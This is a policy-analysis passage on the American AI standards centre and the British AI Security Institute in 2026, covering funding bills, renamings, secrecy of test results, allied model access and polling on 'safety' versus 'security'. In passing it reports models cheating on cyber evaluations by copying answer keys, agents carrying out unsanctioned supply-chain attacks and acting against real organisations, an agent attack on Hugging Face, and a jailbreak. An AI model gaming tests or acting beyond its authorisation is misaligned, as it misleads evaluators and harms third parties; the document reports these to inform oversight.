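A bill in Congress could make the centre's position more secure by establishing it in law and authorising $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called that sum insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

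Transformer gives a more mundane explanation. House rules limit how much a new bill can authorise for an agency, and the limit for the centre was $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

With $20 million, the centre would have a third more than it had in 2026, but the UK institute's annual budget of $89 million would still be more than four times as large. With $100 million, the centre would overtake the institute, at least until the British government starts to spend its extra £120 million. An authorisation only permits spending. Congress would have to provide the money in separate legislation each year and could provide less.

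The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new name would keep the initials CAISI and replace "Standards" with "Security", the word Kyle chose for the British institute. The bill would also keep "AI" in the centre's legal name, despite Trump's order on "super intelligence".

The bill also orders a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the departments responsible for energy, defence or diplomacy. They worry that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with telling the public that a profitable product is dangerous.

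A larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft stalled because it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats would not accept that in the form proposed.

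A law would protect the centre from some but not all of what happened in 2026. An official could no longer abolish the centre or rewrite its purpose with a press statement. But the president could probably still remove a director he disliked, and the law could not ensure that a chief of staff read an evaluation before a meeting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expected that the extra money would let the centre do what it already does, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

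The House does not appear to have voted on the bill by the start of December. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. The unanimous committee vote suggests that it would have support in both parties, although the centre's funding is harder to agree on than its existence.

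### What two cases can show

Both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name and kept testing voluntary, but one institute flourished while the other struggled. The change of name alone therefore can't explain what happened to either, though several other differences between them could.

The most obvious gap is in funding, and it predates the new names. The American institute had up to $10 million for 2024, far less than the Taskforce had received. Congress gave the renamed centre the same for 2026, so its regular budget did not change with its name.

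The governments also viewed the institutes they inherited differently. Labour had no major objection to its institute, but Trump's officials distrusted Biden's AI policy from the start and later fell out with Anthropic, one of the main companies the centre had to work with. Burns lost his job because of the dispute with Anthropic, which nobody could have predicted from Lutnick's statement.

Neither body has a statutory basis, but this matters more in Washington. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so once ministers had decided to give the institute £240 million, they could expect the Commons to approve it. Obernolte could not count on a majority in the same way, and he had to withdraw his amendment despite having a unanimous committee and a sympathetic chairman.

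The location of the companies also matters. The American government can stop an American company from exporting a model, so powerful people fought over the decision about Mythos and pushed the centre's scientists aside to do so. Britain has no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Its scientists are the main thing it has to offer, which gives a prime minister a good reason to listen to them. But without that power, the UK institute is also more exposed if the companies or the White House stop cooperating.

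The order of events also counts against the name as the main cause. Burns left the US centre ten months after its first renaming, and Fall left three months later. The second renaming came in the autumn, after both men had left. The troubles began after Mythos made frontier AI a matter for the most senior people in government, and might well have begun then whatever the centre was called.

The British case shows that an institute named for security can go on studying loss of control, and the American case shows that a name the government likes does not guarantee an institute protection from that government. Lutnick might have closed the American institute in 2025 if it had still been called the "AI Safety Institute", or he might have left it alone. If he would have closed it, the centre's 40 evaluations can be credited to the new name.

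Some effects of a name change would be hard to find even with good records. Suppose a scientist at the US centre thinks of a test for whether models deceive their operators, decides it sounds too much like "safety" for the current management, and proposes a test of hacking ability instead. The centre's budget, headcount and number of evaluations would stay the same, so only an interview with the scientist would reveal the change.

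## Did the results stay public, and did allies keep access?

Outsiders can notice a change in an institute's research only if the institute publishes that research. National security agencies publish little, so treating AI as a security matter raises the worry that governments will keep test results secret and set conditions on sharing models with allies. The American government seems to have done both in 2026. The UK institute, which now has "Security" in its name, kept publishing but lost early access to at least one important model.

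Some of these events are on the public record, while others rest on people who would not give their names.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models | Published order |
| Second week of June | Press reports that White House officials told the US centre to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed people |
| 12 June | The government cuts off foreign access to two Anthropic models | Anthropic's statement |
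| August | The White House finalises a testing framework but does not release it | News reports |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the UK institute | The institute's director confirmed it |
| 24 September | Press reports that the White House asked two companies to hold new models back from British testers | Two unnamed people, then an unnamed British official |
| October | A British minister says the institute is testing the latest models | Statement on the record |
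| 30 November | Burnham's office publishes the institute's letter to him | Published letter |

### How the American reports stopped

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models fall under Trump's early-access order of 2 June. Outside researchers therefore can't look up how capable a model must be for the order to cover it. The order also gives Washington access before every other partner, presumably including allies like Britain.

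About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the US centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on people familiar with the matter. They said the centre was still testing models internally and that the White House had told it to take down its May announcement of three new company agreements. That announcement did disappear, which lends their account some support. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said the entire administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in the reply the paper printed.

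Some officials thought Trump's order had given a new group the work the centre was already doing, and they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross to gain more say over testing. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve the centre's power. If those officials were right, the reports stopped at least partly because of a dispute over who runs the tests, rather than because anyone had found something too dangerous to publish.

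On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government barred the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. It attributed the ban to a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a limited way around the model's safeguards) and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any company. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the ban, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*.

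Anthropic therefore apparently had to infer what evidence the government had against its product. Outsiders knew even less, and could not tell whether officials had overreacted or the company was playing down a serious flaw. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent and set by statute.

The White House finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had not released the text. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a joint letter in which prominent organisations on the left and right asked for the text and warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust.

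Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed a freedom of information request for the framework and sued to get it. The government promptly released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She expected to agree a timetable for further documents very soon.

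Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, describes the framework as a way of deciding which models companies can release. That goes further than the order, which makes participation voluntary. But after 12 June a company might reasonably suspect that refusing would have serious consequences, and no outsider can check the text to see whether that is true.

The halt on publishing was either incomplete or later partly lifted. In July the AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment, written jointly with the US centre, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The two bodies found that it trailed the leading American models. The centre could therefore still join in publishing a finding some weeks after the reported instruction, at least when the finding concerned a foreign model and was favourable to American ones.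 In late 2024 the two institutes had published joint tests of American models, including OpenAI's o1, but it is unclear whether the centre has resumed publishing assessments of American models.

### British access to American models

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June, four days after the restrictions, a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. The minister also promised £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware, which may eventually make Britain less dependent but could not keep an American model available in London in June. One peer said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

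Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only for approved partners, which did not include the UK institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received only the older Mythos 5. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

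Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the gap in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also quotes him as writing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

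De Zoete's careful wording suggests that the institute doesn't need access to every leading model, only to enough of them to know what the industry can do. This is a fair defence of its forecasts, because the best models tend to have similar abilities, but a weaker defence of its work on safeguards. Each company builds its safeguards separately, so a thorough test of Astra can't reveal a weakness in Mythos 5.1.

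Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute was slow to answer the legislators who oversee it, which is a separate matter from how much research it publishes. He told de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute, had waited almost two months for a reply, and had then been offered a date when members would be away.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, who said the request came from Cairncross's office. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6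 Luna. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. None of these sources spoke publicly.

The American official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Bloomberg called it a change of policy. The two descriptions can be reconciled. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, said the institute had tested Astra before its public release, but American testers may well have had it first.

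Whether the British institute tests a model before or after release matters more than whether it tests first. If it tests second but before release, it loses some days or weeks. If it has to wait until release, it can use the same version as any customer, but it misses the period when the company can fix a fault before anyone exploits it. It may also lose access to the versions with some restrictions removed that companies give to trusted testers.

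In October Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon was the only model he named, according to The Indian Express, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. His statement shows that the institute had early access to new American models again, but not that it had received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September. Asked about the American government, Narayan said he was very confident after their conversations, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

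Narayan had been less forthcoming in January, when asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests. Since then, when the news was good, ministers and officials have named Mythos, Fable, Astra and Argon as models that the institute saw.

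Britain continued to cooperate with other allies. It signed an agreement with Australia for the two countries' institutes to share findings, and a joint statement with Germany on "safety and security". In the UK government's announcement of the Australian agreement, Narayan said that no country could tackle the risks alone. Australia and Germany can exchange methods and results with Britain, but neither could have supplied the model that the British institute lacked in September.

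### What publication is for

The AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it publishes because governments, industry, civil society and the public all need clear evidence about where AI is heading. Its output in 2026 shows several more specific uses.

Other researchers can check the test methods, which affect the results. The AI Security Institute found that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured ability, and even how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Two honest laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same model. In July the institute also reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. If a model finds the answer key and copies it, its high score is very little evidence of its ability. A minister can't detect either problem from the score alone,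 but another laboratory can if it has the settings and logs.

Publishing results also makes companies accountable for them. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, the institute published its finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Customers can now ask OpenAI how it responded to the finding and compare the next model with this one.

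Private reports can also lead to fixes. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI fixed them all before the release. Those fixes probably protected more people than most published papers do. But the public cannot check them, and a company that ignored a private warning would face no outside pressure.

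Publication also lets people judge the tester. The institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations without permission. It described its new security measures on 1 October, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Readers can use these disclosures to judge whether the institute was careless or handled the accident well. If a secret laboratory had the same accident, its funders might never find out.

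De Zoete and Burnikell dated their four-page letter to Burnham 29 November, and his office published it the next day. They wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Burnham repeated this to a committee of MPs. Because the letter was public, anyone could compare his version with the text that afternoon, and researchers who think the forecast is wrong can now dispute it.

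Burnham's decision to publish the letter is weaker evidence of openness because the letter supported what he wanted to do at the G20. A better test would be whether he published a letter that said his plans were unnecessary, or that his own department had ignored warnings.

### The case for secrecy, and a middle course

Publishing some findings would help attackers. Suppose testers discover a sentence that makes a popular chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If they publish it immediately, anyone can use it until the company blocks it, which may take a week. Publishing after the fix does much less harm. But if people have downloaded the model, no company can fix their copies, so the sentence stays dangerous for as long as anyone uses them.

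Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it any safer. A government could make a similar argument for keeping its threshold classified. A company that knew the exact limit might build a model that stopped just short of it, and a hostile state might learn which abilities worry American officials most.

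Keeping the abilities of the best models secret stops being useful fairly quickly, however. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Secrecy about a closed model's hacking ability might therefore give defenders about half a year before attackers can get similar ability. Hospitals and banks could have used that time to prepare if someone had told them. In April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) took this view in *AI cyber threats*, warning business leaders that new models were becoming capable of finding weaknesses that only rare experts used to find.

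A middle course would sort the information by what an attacker could do with it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), writing for RUSI, propose something similar for access to models: agreed levels of access for outside evaluators, so that security concerns don't prevent important safety tests. Applied to results, the idea might look like this:

| Information | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test design, scoring rules and computing limits | Everyone | Others can check the method |
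| Overall results for a named model | Everyone | Customers and legislators can hold the company to them |
| Exact test questions | Vetted evaluators | Developers could train on them |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | The company at once, others after a repair | Attackers could use them in the meantime |
| Working instructions for a weapon | A few cleared staff | No repair can take them back |
| Rules for deciding what stays secret | Everyone | Officials could otherwise hide embarrassing results as dangerous ones |

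The UK institute already does much of this. Its trends report gives success rates but leaves out the methods, and DSIT said in December 2025 that the report would be published regularly. The institute has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker before making it public. Summaries can still omit too much. In May 2024 the institute reported on five models without naming them, so readers could not hold any company to the results.

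Even the information in the top row of the table is not always safe to publish. In October 2026 the institute published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. Some developers let only vetted scientists use such tools but describe the tools in papers. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its paper, publishing the paper gives unvetted people most of what the vetting was meant to protect. As coding agents improve, testers will have to be more careful about describing some of their methods.

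### Words, officials or more dangerous models

The dates don't fit the theory that the new names caused the secrecy. The reported halt came a year after Lutnick renamed the US centre, and he had included unclassified evaluations among its tasks. In Britain, Kyle had ruled out discussing test results in public, but the institute then published more than it ever had under its old name. Some of the secrecy also predates the new names, since the gap in the NIST consortium's public records goes back to 2024, when its name still included "Safety".

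The arrival of more dangerous models fits the timing of the American restrictions better. The restrictions came within months of Mythos, and the Journal's reporters linked them to models that can carry out cyberattacks. But the UK institute tested the same models and published much of what it found, including Mythos's performance in simulated attacks. The danger may be a reason to withhold some details, but it did not stop Britain from issuing reports.

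Control by security officials explains more. Accounts of both the halt to American reports and the request about British testers trace them to Cairncross or his office. Contact with security agencies is not enough to explain the restrictions, since the UK institute publishes even though it works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and for a time had a director from GCHQ. The important factor seems to be who decides on publication. British ministers want the institute to look like a world leader, and it earns that reputation by publishing, so they have little reason to silence it. Cairncross did not need the centre's reputation and, if the officials who resented him were right, wanted to take over its role.

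Most likely, Mythos made AI a serious worry for American security officials, who then took charge and handled the results as they handle other sensitive information. The Hindustan Times story notes that a White House security memo of early June named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out the centre. The language of security may have helped these officials, because a civilian office has a harder time defending its role once everyone agrees that the subject is national security. But Cairncross could have made nearly the same claim to Mythos if the centre had still been called a safety institute.

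This explanation depends heavily on unnamed sources and on evidence from only two countries. The planned move of the centre's senior officials to the White House may test it better. If they publish critical assessments of American models from there, control by security officials will look like a much weaker explanation.

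## Do the new words win support?

Defenders of the new names hoped to win over people who distrusted "safety". The institutes need officials and legislators to fund them, researchers to work for them and, less directly, voters whose support can make cuts politically awkward.

A word may appeal to one of these audiences but not another. A voter loses nothing by agreeing with a pollster, while a senator's aide has to consider the party leadership and companies in the senator's state. A researcher who sees "security" in a job advertisement may wonder whether she needs a clearance and whether she can publish. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used this wording.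 About 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The polls' dates and methods also differ, so the audience may not explain the whole gap.

Voters can also hold an opinion without acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of that 27% ranked at least two other issues above AI. A legislator who reads these figures can agree with voters about the risk without acting to reduce it.

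### Experiments on extinction messages

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited in February, May and June 2024.

Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, on one randomly assigned topic: catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically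 significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Belief | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the complaint. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would pass by chance even if none were true. The catastrophe headlines made participants more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and participants still rated immediate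 harms as more likely.

The experiments measured what individuals believed soon after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics of the renamings worried mostly about these effects. Kyle could remove bias from the UK institute's remit no matter how much the public cared about it.

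Extinction did badly as a message when people compared it with others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Participants answered 15 questions and in each picked the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18.

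Of the six message themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came third and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This result gives some support to people who would rather talk to the public about weapons than extinction. But the method only ranks messages against each other. Someone who always finds jobs more compelling than extinction may still find both alarming, and there was no control group to show whether any message changed anyone's mind. The result is also weak evidence against Soares's case for plain speech, which was mainly about what experts tell officials.

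Neither institute's new name refers to the two themes that did best. Kyle came closest to them when he announced work on images of child sexual abuse, but people in the foundation's focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots.

### "Safety" against "security"

No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing only the word "safety" to "security" affects support for an AI policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, comes closest. It asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for "national-security testing" to 78% for the most popular wording.

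| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Safety standards led by government, not companies | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 56% | 65% |

Support for national-security testing was 16 points lower than for safety testing among Democrats and seven points lower among Republicans. The word "security" may not explain these gaps, because the proposals also differ in other ways. One makes tests compulsory before release, and the other has the federal government run them. A voter might support testing but distrust the government to do it. The poll also included only about 340 Republicans, so a difference of a few points between the parties could be due to chance.

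The difference between the parties is a little more convincing because it recurs. More Republicans than Democrats also supported export controls (72% to 61%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). Together with Trump voters' response to messages about weapons, this suggests that security language appeals relatively more to the right, but it doesn't show that such language adds supporters overall. The parties were only a point apart on authorising the federal AI testing office, which Congress was considering at the time, with support from 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans.

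*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a randomised test of Lutnick's choice of "innovation". In its conjoint experiment, people in seven countries chose between invented sets of AI rules whose features the researchers varied at random. On average they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Lutnick's name for the US centre therefore replaced "safety" with the goal they liked less. But they were choosing policies, and might not care what an agency is called. Lutnick was also addressing companies and his own party more than the public in these countries.

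Rivalry with China is a separate message from "safety" or "security". *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research poll of 2,702 American voters from April 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In a poll a year earlier, a majority had also wanted America to keep its lead. Voters seem to support both goals but to prefer safety when they have to choose.

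### What a poll with "safety" in it can show

Large majorities of Americans nearly always favor "safety" in polls. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll by an unnamed pollster in which 79% thought AI safety was more important than having frontier models. Advocates could easily take this as proof that governments should have kept the word "safety".

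A poll that uses the same word for every respondent can't show how much that word affects support. The 79% may distrust technology companies, worry about their jobs, or be reluctant to tell a stranger that they oppose safety. To measure the word's effect, a pollster has to give a random half of the sample a different word.

Comparing a "safety" poll with a "security" poll can't by itself show whether the word changed support, because different samples or methods could also produce a gap. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, 11 points below the result of the July 2023 voter poll. Both polls used the same sentence, so the samples or methods must account for the difference. Of those who disagreed with the sentence, 36% said that other priorities mattered more,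 often naming climate change, which suggests that rewording it would not have won over many of them.

Americans evidently say they are worried about AI even when a poll question mentions neither "safety" nor "security". When the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were "more excited about the growth of artificial intelligence or more concerned about the risks", 56% chose concern and 18% chose excitement.

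### Officials and legislators

The best experiment on legislators predates the institutes. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information, or, as a control, a description of the think tank. Relative to the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so for every 100 offices that responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story.

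Schiff and Schiff also varied whether their emails presented AI policy in ethical or economic terms. Legislators engaged as much with the ethical version as with the economic one, and the researchers' own summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that this held regardless of party. This suggests that conservatives don't only listen to arguments about competitiveness. But the emails were sent in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and more than three years before Vance attacked "safety" in Paris. The study also measured engagement with an email, which is much weaker evidence of support than a vote for a budget.

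National security was not one of the two subjects they compared. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) treats geopolitics as a third way of presenting AI, competing with the economic and ethical ones for policymakers' attention. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". If so, security language could gain the US centre attention while also helping the people who want it to have no powers. Politicians such as Ted Cruz use the China argument confidently, although most voters in the Change Research poll rejected its conclusion, which is another sign that the audiences differ.

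Bills give rougher evidence of whether the new words win support. The AI Security and Innovation Act passed its House committee unanimously, while Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence had no Republican sponsor. The wording may have helped, but the bills also differ in substance, since the first would authorise money for the US centre and the second could send engineers to prison. Testing the effect of the wording would require comparing bills that propose nearly the same thing in different words.

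The advocates who tailored their message to Republicans reported success, and so did the ControlAI staff who spoke bluntly in Britain. Both groups may simply have benefited from turning up in person, prepared and polite, to explain a subject most legislators knew little about.

### Researchers

Expert surveys cover dangers more often than labels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. A security institute therefore works on the experts' most common concern, but nearly three-quarters of them did not choose it.

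Written answers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggest why no single label would satisfy all experts. Asked about the main misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert complained that people dismiss it as impossible. Another said that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The first expert might accept either name, but the second would probably find "security" too narrow and might see "safety" as the companies' own word.

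Researchers' behavior is better evidence than their fears. The UK institute's growth and its grants for alignment research show that a good number of scientists will accept jobs and money from a body called the AI Security Institute, but not how many saw the name and didn't apply. Because funding for alignment research is scarce, people may also put up with a name they dislike, much as Biderman accepted NIST's rewritten research plan as necessary for survival.

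Job conditions probably matter more to academics than the institute's name does. A young researcher needs publications to get her next job, and a foreign one may not be able to get a security clearance. If the word "security" puts academics off, it may be because they expect secrecy, and guaranteeing in the job advertisement that staff can publish might remove most of the effect.

### The incidents as another explanation

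AI got far more political attention in 2026 than in 2025, and "safety" returned to official documents. The institutes had changed their names by June 2025, but the sharpest change in Washington came after Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Supporters of the new names could say the names made the subject respectable, and campaigners for plain speech could credit their own bluntness, but neither explanation fits this timing very well.

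Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held on either side of the July disclosures, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The July script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants began to treat catastrophe as a real possibility.

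Engagious calls the effect "sizable", but the groups were small and this was not a randomised experiment. The August script also had other changes, such as an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The story made the danger more believable, but it wasn't needed to win support for the proposed rules, which participants had backed in July even when they didn't worry about catastrophe.

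Most of the participants had never heard of the attack before the researchers described it, so it can't have already changed their minds. The attack is a better explanation for the behaviour of officials, who certainly knew about it. Lieu's off-switch bill and the White House accord's clause on hacking both came after the attack.

Public concern about AI was already high before the July incidents. In January 2026, 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned than excited about AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). The figure for likely voters nationally was 56% in June. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reports that 57% of registered voters told NBC News in March that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Measuring the effect of the July incidents on public opinion would require asking similar samples the same question just before and after them.

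The break-in may also have made the choice between "safety" and "security" less important. Security officials saw an intrusion into a company's network, while safety researchers saw a model doing something nobody had told it to do. Both descriptions were accurate, so an official who had avoided one term could use the other to ask for much the same controls.

### The midterm exit poll

In an NBC exit poll on 3 November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Lau and colleagues took this as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to deal with AI. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

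Both figures can be accurate, because a voter can call five things major factors but will probably name the cost of living if she has to pick one. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). The polling firm SSRS conducted one large survey for several outlets, including the Associated Press, so agreement between newsrooms may not be independent confirmation (NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026)).

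The NBC figure also combines AI with data centres, which people can dislike for reasons unrelated to what the models inside them can do. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* lists complaints about noise, water, property values and electricity bills, and reports that opposition rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. On election day the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Someone who votes against a data centre because of noise may have no view on whether the government should test models for deception.

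Some of the anger does seem to be about AI itself. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres in the same group as health insurers and drug companies. Brent Buchanan, the firm's founder, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and worry about surveillance. Legislators who want to regulate AI can reasonably expect voters to approve, but neither poll shows whether "safety" or "security" would be the better word for a bill's title.

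### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people a short, accurate description of an office that tests frontier AI, including one test of whether a model helps with pathogens and one of whether it disobeys. The description would be the same for everyone except for the office's name, which would be randomly assigned as the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or, as a neutral comparison, the AI Testing Office. Half of each group would first read a paragraph about the Hugging Face attack, and the other half an unrelated paragraph of equal length. The researchers could then compare the effect of the name with the effect of the incident.

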